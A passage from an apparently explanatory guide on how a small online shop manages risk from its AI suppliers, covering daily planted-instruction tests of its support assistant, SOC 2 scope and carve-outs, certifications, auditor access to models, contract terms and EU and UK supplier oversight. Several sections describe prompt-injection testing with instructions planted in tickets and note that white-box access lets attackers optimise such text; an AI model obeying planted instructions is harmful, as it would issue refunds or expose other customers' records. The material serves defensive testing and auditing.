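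3. **Release it gradually.** The new version starts with 5% of conversations, or 1,000 a day, and staff approve its refunds. The shop should finish the switch at least a month before the old version shuts down, so that it can still go back.
4. **Check it every day.** The shop sends 20 planted tickets and asks the 250 short-list questions. Even at 5 cents a day, the questions cost less than $20 a year.

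The daily tickets can reliably detect only a large failure. If the shop raises an alarm when three or more of the 20 succeed, a model with a 2% failure rate will cause a false alarm about once every five months. A model with a 20% failure rate will trigger the alarm about four days in five, but one with a 5% failure rate will trigger it only about one day in 13. To help detect smaller rises, the shop should also add up the daily results, which cover 590 tests in a month.

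The short-list questions give a false alarm on about 5% of days, or 18 days a year. Waiting for two alarms in a row cuts that to about one a year but adds a day's delay.

Somebody has to decide in advance which results will stop or reverse a release, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result after weeks of work on a new version. The thresholds below assume that 12 of the 590 planted instructions succeeded on the old version.

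| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| 24 or more of 590 planted instructions succeed on the new version | Keep the old version; change the instructions and retest |
| 3 or more of the day's 20 succeed | Hold all refunds for staff approval and run the full test that day |
| Answers to the short-list questions differ from the saved set two days running | Run the full test and ask the supplier what changed |
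| The lookup tool rejects ten times the usual number of requests for other customers' records | Return to the old version if the rise began with the new one; otherwise switch off the tool |

Returning to the old version won't help if the fault is in the supplier's servers. The shop could keep a second way to reach the same model, such as through a cloud company that also sells it. That would have avoided most of the trouble in Anthropic's case, but the shop would have to check the second company's storage terms and run its tests there too.

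The shop can't go back to the old version once it has shut down, so it should keep a second model that has passed the same 590 tests, even if that model writes less fluent replies. If neither model is safe to use, the assistant can fall back to a simple menu that shows order status through ordinary code, while staff handle refunds. Replacing the supplier altogether takes much longer.

The shop can't pin the model behind the help desk's AI feature or query it directly. If the shop ever turns the feature on, it can put a few made-up tickets through a test account each week, some with planted instructions, and read the summaries. A dozen tickets are too few to detect a rise from 2% to 5%, but they may show that the help-desk company has changed something without telling its customers.

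## Setting the scope of an audit

The shop's daily tests can show that a model has changed, but not whether its maker cancels the accounts of engineers who leave or reviews changes before releasing them. For that, the shop has to rely on an auditor who has seen the maker's records. Most large suppliers pay for such an audit and show customers the report. But the supplier decides what the audit covers, so the shop has to check which products, dates and companies the auditor examined.

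### What a SOC 2 report contains

A supplier is most likely to offer a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the company's controls under standards from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). The report can cover five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Fitzgerald (2026) explains in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* that only security is compulsory, and that companies add the others to match what they have promised customers. A supplier can therefore advertise zero data retention and hold a SOC 2 report that leaves out confidentiality, in which case the auditor may never have tested whether the supplier deletes any data.

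The company's management writes a *system description*, which sets out the products, machines, staff, data and procedures that the report covers. The auditor checks that the description is accurate, but management chooses what the system includes. If the help-desk company describes its ticketing product and leaves out the AI feature, the auditor can give a favourable opinion that doesn't help the shop.

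Management also designs the controls. The AICPA's criteria set goals, such as giving access only to people who need it, and the auditor judges whether the company's own controls meet them. One supplier may review its staff's access every month and another once a year, and both can get a favourable opinion.

According to the Control Institute's *Availability Criteria (A1)*, a Type I report covers only whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year. Suppose the model's maker has a rule that managers must cancel a departing engineer's accounts within a day. For a Type I report dated 30 June, the auditor would confirm that the rule exists and makes sense. For a Type II report, the auditor would also take a list of everyone who left during the year, pick some of them and check when their accounts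 closed.

Type II is much stronger evidence, but the auditor still checks only a sample. If a control fails 2% of the time and the auditor checks 25 cases, the sample has about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of containing no failures.

### Carve-outs and assumed controls

Most suppliers depend on other companies, called subservice organisations in SOC 2. A supplier's audit can handle them in two ways. With the inclusive method, the auditor tests controls at both companies and gives an opinion on both, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*. With the carve-out method, the auditor leaves out the other company's controls. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* adds that the system description must still state what the excluded company does and what types of controls the supplier expects it to have.

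The inclusive method requires the other company to open its records to someone else's auditor. A cloud company with thousands of customers has little reason to do that for each of them, so carve-outs are common. Management may still pick either method in a SOC 2, according to a comparison of AICPA examinations published by the Department of Labor (2022). The AICPA's separate examination of a company's whole cybersecurity programme doesn't allow carve-outs, and management has to describe every control in the programme, even those that another company performs.

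Under both methods, the report also lists complementary user entity controls, which are controls the supplier assumes its customers operate. The model maker might assume, for example, that customers keep their API keys secret and remove former employees from their accounts. If the shop leaves a former engineer's login active, the auditor's favourable opinion of the maker's access controls doesn't protect the shop's account.

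### How a control can go untested in every report

These exclusions and assumptions can add up along a chain of suppliers. Suppose three companies each have a SOC 2 report, and a customer wants to know whether anyone deletes the shop's conversations after the model answers.

1. The shop's report carves out the model's maker and assumes that the maker deletes conversations.
2. The maker's report carves out the inference provider that runs the model, and assumes that the inference provider deletes them.
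3. The inference provider's auditor tested that the service stores nothing once a customer switches storage off. The report lists switching it off as the customer's duty.

In the third report, the customer is the maker. All three reports can be accurate and favourable even if the inference provider keeps every conversation because nobody at the maker changed the setting.

A careful auditor at the maker should catch this. Schellman, an audit firm, advises companies that carve out a supplier to read that supplier's report, find the duties it assigns to customers and check that they are performing those duties. The shop can't see whether the maker did so, but it can list every assumption in the reports it receives and note which auditor tested each one. It can then ask the supplier about any assumption with no auditor listed.

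### The shop's audit for 2026

Suppose some brands that sell through the shop want a Type II report on its support assistant for calendar year 2026. The shop carves out the model's maker and asks for the maker's latest report, which covers 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026.

The shop had assumed that the maker ran the model on its own machines. The report names an inference provider that runs it for the maker, but the audit did not cover that provider's controls. The shop adds the provider to its inventory and responsibility table and asks the maker for a report on it, but the maker has none to share.

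| Whose controls | 1 January to 30 September (273 days) | 1 October to 31 December (92 days) |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | The shop's auditor tests them | The shop's auditor tests them |
| The model's maker | The maker's auditor tested them | No tested evidence |
| The inference provider | No tested evidence | No tested evidence |

The 92-day gap matters because an audit period that ended on 30 September would have missed any break-in that began in October, a month when many AI platforms disclosed incidents. The missing layer is more serious. The inference provider's machines hold the shop's conversations in readable form while the model works on them, and the shop has no tested evidence about those machines for any part of the year.

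Neither gap necessarily changes the opinion in the shop's own report. When the maker is carved out, the shop's auditor examines how the shop monitors its suppliers, and may be satisfied that someone read the maker's report and followed up on the problems. The brands could then receive a favourable report and overlook the missing layer, so the shop should tell them about it in the system description.

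The shop could close the 92-day gap by moving its own audit year to match the maker's. This works for one supplier but not for six with different year-ends. The shop would probably do better to ask the maker whether it can keep the shop's requests on audited machines, and to send less data until it can.

### What a bridge letter adds

When the period covered by a supplier's report ends before the customer's audit period does, the supplier often offers a *bridge letter*, in which its management states that its controls haven't materially changed since then or describes the changes. Open Exam Prep's *22.3 Service Organizations, SOC Reports, and CUECs*, a study guide for accountants, warns that such a letter is not audit evidence and is generally insufficient on its own.

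The letter is still worth requesting because someone at the supplier has to ask whether anything has changed and sign the answer. If the supplier replaced its login system in November, the letter should mention it. If the supplier signs a false letter, the shop has a written statement to point to later.

No auditor tests the statements in the letter, and management can report only the problems it knows about. If Fireworks had signed a letter on 5 October, the day before it discovered its first intruder, it could have honestly reported no incidents. The shop should therefore ask for a letter dated after 31 December that covers all 92 days, and ask specifically about security incidents as well as changes to controls. The letter also won't help with the inference provider, because the maker's auditor never tested that company's controls.

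Tested evidence for the 92 days should arrive with the maker's next report. If that report covers the year to 30 September 2027, the shop will receive it in late 2027 at the earliest, long after its own auditor has finished. Meanwhile, the shop can collect some evidence itself. It already sends planted tickets to the model every day, and it can try to retrieve a made-up conversation once a month and keep the dated results. Its auditor can examine those records, although they can't show who has access to the maker's machines.

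### Proposed changes to SOC 2

The AICPA has proposed new criteria with more emphasis on AI and suppliers. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft adds points about prompt manipulation, monitoring of models, and training data. Fitzgerald describes two further additions, on how a company assesses its subservice organisations and how it evaluates outside components, including AI models and APIs. Under these criteria, an auditor could ask the help-desk company how it chose the model that reads its customers' tickets.

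These additions are "points of focus", which guide auditors but don't bind the company. Fitzgerald notes that guidance on applying the criteria to AI is still being prepared. Her employer, Secureframe, sells software for SOC 2 preparation and benefits when companies start early. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to audits that begin on or after 31 December 2027. The shop's auditor will therefore use the current criteria, from 2017, for the 2026 report.

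The AICPA also wants to update the rules for the system description, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026).

### ISO/IEC 42001, FedRAMP and STAR for AI

Suppliers may offer other certificates as well as a SOC 2 report, or in place of one. They cover different things.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its AI systems affect people, and correct the problems it finds. An outside certification body audits how the organisation does this, normally returns each year, and issues certificates that last three years. The organisation compares its controls with a list of 38 in the standard and explains which it has left out.

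The certificate contains a short statement of scope and no test results. It is good evidence that the model's maker has a process for assessing prompt injection, but the shop can't learn from it how often planted tickets fool the model. The certificate may also cover only one division or product.

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use. The shop isn't an agency, but some of its suppliers may hold FedRAMP approval. In May 2026 the programme renamed its authorisations "certifications" and replaced its impact levels with classes A to D, according to its changelog (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced new rules that become compulsory for everyone on 1 January 2027. They make a faster route called 20x widely available. The older route, Rev5, closes to new applicants on 11 June 2027.

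FedRAMP limits a supplier's freedom to choose its own scope. Its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires the assessment to include everything likely to handle federal customers' data or affect its security. When the service depends on another company, the supplier must document how and why it uses that company and what it does to limit the possible harm. Since 2 November, FedRAMP's public marketplace has listed these outside resources for each service and shown which are certified. A supplier can still rely on an uncertified company, but anyone can now look up whether it does. By contrast, SOC 2 customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read about a carve-out.

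AI services follow the same scope rules as other cloud services. FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to some conversational AI services in August 2025, while 20x was still a pilot. To qualify, a service needed evidence of demand from federal agencies, separation of customers' data, and features such as single sign-on and role-based access. None of the criteria covered how well the model resists planted instructions.

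A certified version of a product may differ from the one most customers buy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes separate versions that initially lack some of the commercial features. If the shop used OpenAI's ordinary API, it couldn't assume that the certification covered its requests. FedRAMP's marketplace also lists this approval as a 20x pilot certification. FedRAMP did not announce its first full 20x certification in Class C, the equivalent of the old "moderate" level, until November 2026.

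The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for companies that make, host or use AI. Its STAR for AI programme lists suppliers that have assessed themselves against the catalogue. When the programme started in October 2025, Level 1 required the supplier to fill in a questionnaire, and Level 2 required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a questionnaire scored by an automated tool. Under those rules, an outside auditor has examined how a Level 2 supplier manages AI, but the supplier's answers about individual controls in the Matrix are self-reported.

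| Evidence | What an outsider examines | Treatment of the supplier's own suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | Chosen controls over a past period | Tested or carved out, as management prefers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the organisation manages AI | The organisation must manage them; the auditor doesn't normally test them |
| FedRAMP certification | Security of everything likely to affect federal data | Named in public, with the reason for using them |
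| STAR for AI, Level 1 | Nothing; the supplier assesses itself | Whatever the supplier reports |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | The same as for ISO/IEC 42001, plus a score for the questionnaire | As for ISO/IEC 42001, plus the supplier's own answers |

More certificates are coming. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced one covering the business risks of AI systems and agents. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of its kind.

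A recent SOC 2 Type II report that includes confidentiality is probably the most useful of these documents for the shop's hosted model, since it contains tests and their results. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can supplement the report but not replace it.

### One control tested in three places

The AI Controls Matrix has separate auditing guidelines for each kind of company, which help show why an audit of the model's maker can't cover the shop. One control, input validation, requires a company to check incoming text and to filter, change or block anything hostile. The table draws on three 2026 documents from the Cloud Security Alliance: *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*.

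| Company audited | What the auditor looks for | What this means for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model's maker | Protection in the model itself against hostile prompts, including ones in other languages, in code or in images | Whether the model obeys an instruction planted in a ticket |
| Builder of the application | Working filters in the application, updated as attacks change | Whether the shop screens old tickets before the assistant reads them |
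| Customer using AI | Rules and checks suited to the customer's own use | Whether the shop tested the help desk's AI feature before letting it read tickets |

The shop appears in two rows because it built the assistant but only bought the help desk. At all three companies, the auditor also checks that people regularly attack the system to find weaknesses and that the company fixes what they find.

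Suppose the maker's testers planted instructions in thousands of documents, and the model obeyed 2% of them. The maker's auditor could reasonably conclude that the maker tests its model well. That audit wouldn't show that the shop forgot to screen the 300,000 tickets already in its index, though it screens new ones. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that customers don't rely solely on their suppliers' audits, and to ask how a customer keeps its assurance current when a supplier updates a model. The shop can answer with its results from the 590 planted tickets.

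The instructions for this control require an auditor to verify that the company measures how well its filters work, but they don't set a maximum success rate for attacks. Two companies could pass with very different rates, so the shop should ask for the rate.

### How much access an auditor needs

A SOC 2 auditor mostly examines the organisation around a model, including its access lists and change records. Evaluating the model itself requires a different kind of audit, and researchers and AI companies disagree about how much access those auditors need.

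Most outside evaluators can only send a model text and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should have white-box access, which would let them examine the model's weights and internal calculations and retrain it. They also want auditors to see information from outside the model, such as how the company trained it and the results of its own tests.

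White-box access makes attacks much more efficient. A program can use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a text would most increase the chance that the model follows a planted instruction, whereas an auditor limited to queries has to guess the wording. Briefly retraining the model can also reveal abilities that its safety training hid but did not remove.

With black-box access, an auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately. If no planted instruction works, the model may be resisting them, or a filter in front of it may be blocking them all. The difference matters to the shop because the supplier may loosen the filter next month, and a model that had been protected only by the filter would then start following planted instructions.

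Suppliers have good reasons to refuse auditors access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying and without its maker's safeguards. Training methods are trade secrets, and stored conversations contain other customers' private text. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) accept companies' concerns about security, privacy and intellectual property as legitimate. Supporting an auditor also takes time from engineers who know the system.

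Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can study a model without taking a copy. Auditors could work on the company's premises or through an interface that returns the model's internal calculations but not its weights, and they could sign confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. Beers and Toner describe another method, which uses software from the non-profit OpenMined. The auditor writes a program, the company approves it and runs it on the confidential data, and the auditor receives only the result. This protects the data well, but a company could refuse to approve the programs most likely to embarrass it.

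More recent proposals grade audits by depth. Charnock and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels. At the first, evaluators can only query the model and receive minimal information, while at the third they have white-box access and comprehensive information. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Neither scheme obliges a company to grant access, but both would let a customer see how thorough an evaluation was, such as whether "independent experts tested our model" means two weeks of queries or three months with the weights.

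A good audit would examine the model with access to its weights and also query the public service from an ordinary account, without telling the supplier when. Queries alone can miss serious weaknesses, as Casper and colleagues argue, but access to the weights doesn't show that customers receive the same model. An auditor who studied only Meta's published Llama weights would have missed the differences that Gao and colleagues found in some companies' versions.

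The shop can't demand any of this, since the right to inspect a supplier has to come from a contract or a regulator. It also doesn't need white-box access for its most important controls, because the refund limits and the lookup tool are in its own code, which its auditor can read in full.

### Reading a supplier's report

The shop should read the exceptions in a SOC 2 report before the opinion. An exception is an auditor's test that a control failed. A report can contain several and still carry an unqualified opinion, which means the auditor found the controls good enough overall. Open Exam Prep's *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls* suggests weighing each exception by its cause, frequency and severity, among other things.

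A small sample makes it hard to judge how often a control fails. Suppose the auditor checked 25 engineers who had left the model's maker and found three who still had working accounts a week after leaving. That is 12% of the sample, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. The shop needs to find out whether any of the three accounts gave access to customers' conversations. The maker's management may add a response saying it has fixed the problem, but the auditor normally doesn't test that response, so the shop should look for the same control in next year's report.

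The shop should also compare the list of carved-out companies with the supplier's list of subprocessors. If a company appears only among the subprocessors, the shop should ask whether the auditor tested that company's controls.

The last column shows what the shop might find in the maker's report.

| What to check | Questions to ask | Finding and next step |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the description name the product and features the shop uses? Which of the five categories does it cover? | It covers the API, but only for security and availability. Ask for evidence that the maker deletes conversations. |
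| Period | Is it a Type II report? Which days of the shop's audit year does it miss? | It misses 92 days. Ask for a bridge letter dated after 31 December, and keep the shop's own test results. |
| Exclusions | Which companies does it carve out, and who has audited them? | It carves out the inference provider, and no report is available. Tell the shop's auditor and send less data. |
| Exceptions | Is the opinion unqualified? Which controls failed, how often, and could the failures have exposed the shop's data? | The opinion is unqualified, but three of 25 former engineers kept their accounts. Ask what those accounts could open. |
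| Customer duties | What does the supplier assume the shop does? Who at the shop does it, and can they prove it? | The shop must remove former staff from the maker's website. One engineer who left in May still has a login. Remove it today. |

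## Contract terms and regulators' powers over suppliers

The shop now has several requests for the model's maker, including a bridge letter, a report on the inference provider and evidence of deletion. The maker can refuse them all, because the standard terms the shop accepted cover none of them. A large customer would have asked for these things before signing, and a European bank could also cite a law.

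### Terms that decide whether a control can be added later

In the table, the rights under standard terms come from what large suppliers publish and, where personal data is involved, from European data protection law. The third column shows what a bank or government department might reasonably ask for.

| Term | Under standard terms | What a large customer can seek | What a small customer can do instead |
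|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | "Without undue delay" for personal data, with no fixed number of hours | A 24-hour deadline and a list of affected files | Plant a fake key that sends an alert; count requests |
| Notice of model changes | At OpenAI, from two weeks for preview models to six months for some others | A guaranteed life for each version, and notice before safety filters change | Pin the version and test it daily |
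| Notice of new subprocessors | An announcement and a chance to object | A veto, or early exit with a refund | Subscribe to the list; check settings when a change takes effect |
| Inspection | Usually an audit report, under a confidentiality agreement | Visits by the customer's own auditor | Share an audit with other customers |
| Security tests | Tests of the customer's own application | A yearly attack on a test copy of the service | Attack its own assistant; ask for a summary of the supplier's latest test |
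| Logs | Usage figures and, on some plans, an administrator log | Records of which supplier staff opened its data | Record every request itself |
| Deletion | At OpenAI, logs go within 30 days, with exceptions | Zero data retention, and written confirmation when the contract ends | Send less; delete files after each job |
| Help with leaving | Whatever the product can export | Several months' service at the old price during the move | Keep its own copies; sign for one year instead of three |

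Some of these substitutes, such as the shop's own record of its requests, work well. But the shop can't find out for itself which files a thief copied from a supplier's machines. Even Notion, a much larger customer, had to wait for Fireworks to tell it. If the shop can get only one contract change, it should ask for a deadline for incident notices.

The 24-hour deadline should run from when the supplier has good reason to suspect a breach. If it runs from when the supplier confirms one, the supplier can investigate for three weeks before the 24 hours start. Even an incomplete warning lets a customer disconnect, as Notion did, though suppliers can fairly object that early notices are often wrong.

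The right to object to a subprocessor is weaker than it sounds. The help-desk company won't rebuild its AI feature because one shop objects to the new model supplier, so the shop will have to accept the change, switch the feature off or leave. Leaving is expensive if the shop gets no refund for the rest of a three-year contract.

The shop doesn't need a special contract clause to test attacks on its own assistant, but the maker's misuse monitoring may flag the 590 planted tickets as a real attack. The shop should ask the maker before running them, because the assistant would also stop working if the maker suspended the shop's account.

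European data protection law gives customers a right to audit companies that process personal data for them, but few small customers can afford to use it. If inspecting a help-desk company cost $60,000, twenty shops that use it could share the inspection for $3,000 each, and the company would have to answer only one set of questions. The shops would have to agree on what to inspect, and some might be competitors.

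Buying less is simpler, because if the shop leaves the help desk's AI feature off, it doesn't need terms about that feature's model, logs or retention. The shop can also ask whether the supplier has a standard addendum for banks. The supplier doesn't have to offer it to a shop, but its lawyers may find it easier to reuse existing wording than to approve new clauses.

### The contracts that DORA requires

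Suppliers write such addenda because of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, lists banks, insurers, investment firms and payment institutions among the companies it covers. DORA does not cover the shop, but it probably covers the shop's payment service if that service operates in the EU.

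Each financial company must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services, and supervisors can demand to see all of it. The register resembles the shop's inventory but is organised by contract, so it could easily omit a meeting-notes app that an employee connected without telling anyone.

Article 30 of the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in full, requires every contract to state where the supplier will process and store data. The supplier must give advance notice if it plans to change those locations. It must also help after an incident, either free or at a price fixed beforehand. The contract must cover termination, the return of data and cooperation with the authorities.

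Contracts for services that support a "critical or important function" need further terms:

- measurable performance targets, and notice of anything that could seriously affect the supplier's ability to meet them
- contingency plans that the supplier has tested
- cooperation in the customer's threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers
- rights for the customer, its auditor and its supervisor to inspect the supplier
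- a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the customer moves

Suppose a small bank buys the same help-desk product as the shop. If answering tickets isn't a critical or important function, the law guarantees the bank the basic terms but not inspections or a transition period. The bank would have to negotiate for those, even though the AI feature reads its customers' complaints.

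Article 30 also doesn't mention changes of model. If the performance targets cover only uptime and response times, a supplier can switch to a model that obeys more planted instructions and still meet every target. The bank could add a target for this, such as obeying at most 2% of an agreed set of planted instructions. The supplier might object that the result also depends on the bank's own instructions and filters, so the bank and supplier would need to test the model without them.

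The inspection right is "unrestricted", but the bank and the supplier can agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. A supplier whose machines serve thousands of customers can raise that concern about many inspections, and the bank may get another audit report instead. Springlex's *Article 8 Contractual clauses* reproduces a technical standard that lets banks pool audits and security tests where appropriate, though each bank remains responsible for its own risks.

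A bank may have a right in law without having written it into its contracts. A supervisor writing in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) urges banks to close their remaining gaps promptly and announces on-site checks of how they manage suppliers. AI is also increasing the pressure. *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes a statement of 31 July 2026 in which the EU's financial supervisors set out how companies should manage risks from the most advanced models. The firm expects suppliers to face closer questions about security and subcontracting as a result.

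### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

DORA also lets the three European Supervisory Authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, directly oversee some suppliers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how they chose the first group. They collected the registers from financial companies, assessed which suppliers were critical, and gave those suppliers a chance to respond. To be designated critical, a supplier has to meet numerical thresholds and then pass a broader assessment of factors including how much disruption its failure could cause and whether many companies rely on the same subcontractors.

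The European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical on 18 November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also names Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. Some of these companies make AI models, but none of the 19 is a specialist model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

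At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation as critical suppliers under DORA in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. DORA allows suppliers to apply for designation, and a developer might do so in the hope of reassuring cautious banks. The officials gave no timetable and announced no new designations. In *One year into DORA application*, IBM expects the authorities to reassess which suppliers are critical using data from 2026.

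One of the three authorities becomes the *lead overseer* of each designated supplier. The law firm Osborne Clarke publishes the articles that govern its work, which proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The lead overseer examines records, questions staff and inspects premises. A supplier that refuses can face repeated financial penalties.
2. Within three months of finishing, the overseer sends the supplier its recommendations.
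3. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why it won't.
4. If the supplier doesn't reply, or its explanation is inadequate, the overseer normally names it in public.
5. National supervisors tell financial companies about the risks. As a last resort, they can order those companies to suspend the service or end their contracts.

An inspection that ended on 31 January could therefore lead to recommendations on 30 April and a reply on 29 June. By then the supplier of a hosted model may have replaced the version the overseer examined.

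### The UK's critical third parties regime

The UK has a similar regime but took longer to use it. The law came into force on 1 January 2025, and MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year* reported that no supplier had been designated as the first anniversary approached, despite warnings from lawmakers. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.

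On 17 November, the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). There are now nine designated firms, none of them a specialist model developer.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Designated suppliers | 19 | 9 |
| Who designates them | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury, after consulting the regulators and the supplier |
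| Main test | Importance to the financial sector and how easily customers could replace the supplier | Whether a failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system |
| Main power over the supplier | Inspections and recommendations | Rules that regulators can enforce, and investigations |
| Who manages the remaining risk | Each financial company | Each financial company |

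The most important difference between the British and EU regimes is that British regulators can make rules for suppliers. Parliament gave the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority power to "set and enforce rules" for designated suppliers (HM Treasury, 2024). If an EU overseer wants a supplier to separate its development machines from customers' files, it can only recommend this. British regulators could require it, but only for the services that the financial system relies on. They don't oversee the rest of the supplier's business.

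American regulators are moving in the same direction. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that regulators proposed in September to supervise the companies that run banks' core systems more closely. They complained that these suppliers sometimes give banks little transparency. The same day, *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* (Pape, 2026) reported that New York's regulator wants firms to identify where several critical functions depend on one supplier.

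### How much banks depend on a few AI suppliers

Regulators have better figures for AI use than for dependence on particular suppliers. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many of these banks would lose a service if one model developer failed.

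The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, included a case study of the AI supply chain in its October 2025 report. It identified concentration and the difficulty of replacing suppliers as vulnerabilities. The report found dependence on outside suppliers particularly hard to monitor because data was limited and the market lacked transparency. Investment Executive's *As AI takes off, regulators struggle to keep up* quotes the report's conclusion that monitoring was "still at an early stage".

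The DORA registers could provide some of the missing data. But a bank may use a model through office software or a help desk, in which case its contract is with the software company. Supervisors can count the bank's dependence on the model's developer only if the bank identifies its suppliers' suppliers.

The incident figures below cover all technology suppliers, not just those that provide AI. A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents* reports 3,383 major incidents in EU finance in 2025. Nearly a third began with failures at outside companies, though the direct effects on customers and transactions were generally limited. Only 10% of the 3,383 incidents were related to cybersecurity, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. The European Central Bank found that about one in five cyber incidents affecting euro area banks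 started at a supplier, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026).

### Whether direct oversight solves the problem

The best argument for direct oversight is that customers cannot address some weaknesses themselves, such as those in Fireworks' development machines. An overseer with the right to enter a supplier's premises could find such weaknesses and press the supplier to fix them on behalf of every bank at once.

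But an inference provider like Fireworks may never be important enough to European finance to be designated, and the help-desk company almost certainly won't be. The authorities currently oversee even a large model developer only indirectly, through the cloud companies that sell its models. They have begun asking designated suppliers how they identify and reduce AI-related threats, according to Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent, detect and manage AI*, and will use the answers to decide what to examine later.

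The EU's last resort, ordering banks to stop using a supplier, is hardest to use against the suppliers that most banks depend on. Supervisors can give a few dozen banks time to move and then order them off a service, but if most banks use it, the order could cause the disruption that the law is meant to prevent. Suppliers know that supervisors have to consider this risk before they act.

Many of the designated suppliers are American, and WatersTechnology's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* reports doubts about how much control EU regulators can exert over foreign technology companies. Steven Maijoor of the Dutch central bank is more worried about dependence, and says in Bloomberg's *AI Raises Big Tech’s Systemic Threat to EU Banks, Watchdog Warns* (2025) that using more AI also means relying more on companies outside Europe. Better security at those companies wouldn't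 reduce that reliance. EU lawmakers considered strict limits on how much financial companies could depend on a supplier, but decided against them for now because they might hinder business and restrict freedom of contract.

Suppliers have mostly welcomed designation in public, at least in the UK. Their most likely complaints are about cost and duplication. In the EU, they pay fees in proportion to their turnover, which cover the full cost of overseeing them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle now answer to both European and British overseers, who could ask for different changes to the same system. Bloomberg's European director told Wraight's paper that "a coherent global approach will be key". The European and British overseers signed a cooperation agreement in January 2026, which should help them coordinate.

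Neither regime reduces the bank's own work. The European Central Bank, in a passage that IBM quotes, says oversight is meant to "complement, not substitute" a bank's own management of its suppliers. An overseer may confirm that a cloud company keeps its customers' databases separate, but it won't check whether a bank's assistant looks up only the signed-in customer's account.

The shop may benefit from this oversight even though it is not a bank. If an overseer persuades the shop's cloud company to improve its access controls, the company will probably do so for every customer. But the recommendations go to the cloud company and the financial supervisors, so the shop would normally hear about a weakness only if the company refused to fix it and the overseer made that public.

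## Replacing or cutting off a supplier

If the help-desk company refuses better terms, the shop can leave when the contract ends, but if an intruder is in that company's systems, the shop has to disconnect immediately. An emergency cut-off takes hours and leaves the shop without the service, while a planned replacement takes months and keeps the service running. The shop can cut off a supplier before deciding whether to replace it, and reconnect if the supplier shows that it has fixed the problem.

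### The emergency cut-off

Suppose the help-desk company writes at 9 a.m. that someone may have read its customers' access tokens. The shop works in this order:

1. **Revoke credentials.** The head of infrastructure disables the help desk's token in the order system and ends any open sessions. This comes first because an intruder may be using the token already. Disabling a token is better than deleting it, because investigators can still match it to entries in the log.
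2. **Stop data flows.** The shop redirects its support address to a mailbox it runs itself and removes the help desk's chat box from its website. The chat box is the supplier's code running in customers' browsers, so an intruder who altered it might read what customers type elsewhere on the page.
3. **Disable features.** An administrator turns off ticket summaries, automatic replies and connections to other products, any of which could pass old tickets on.
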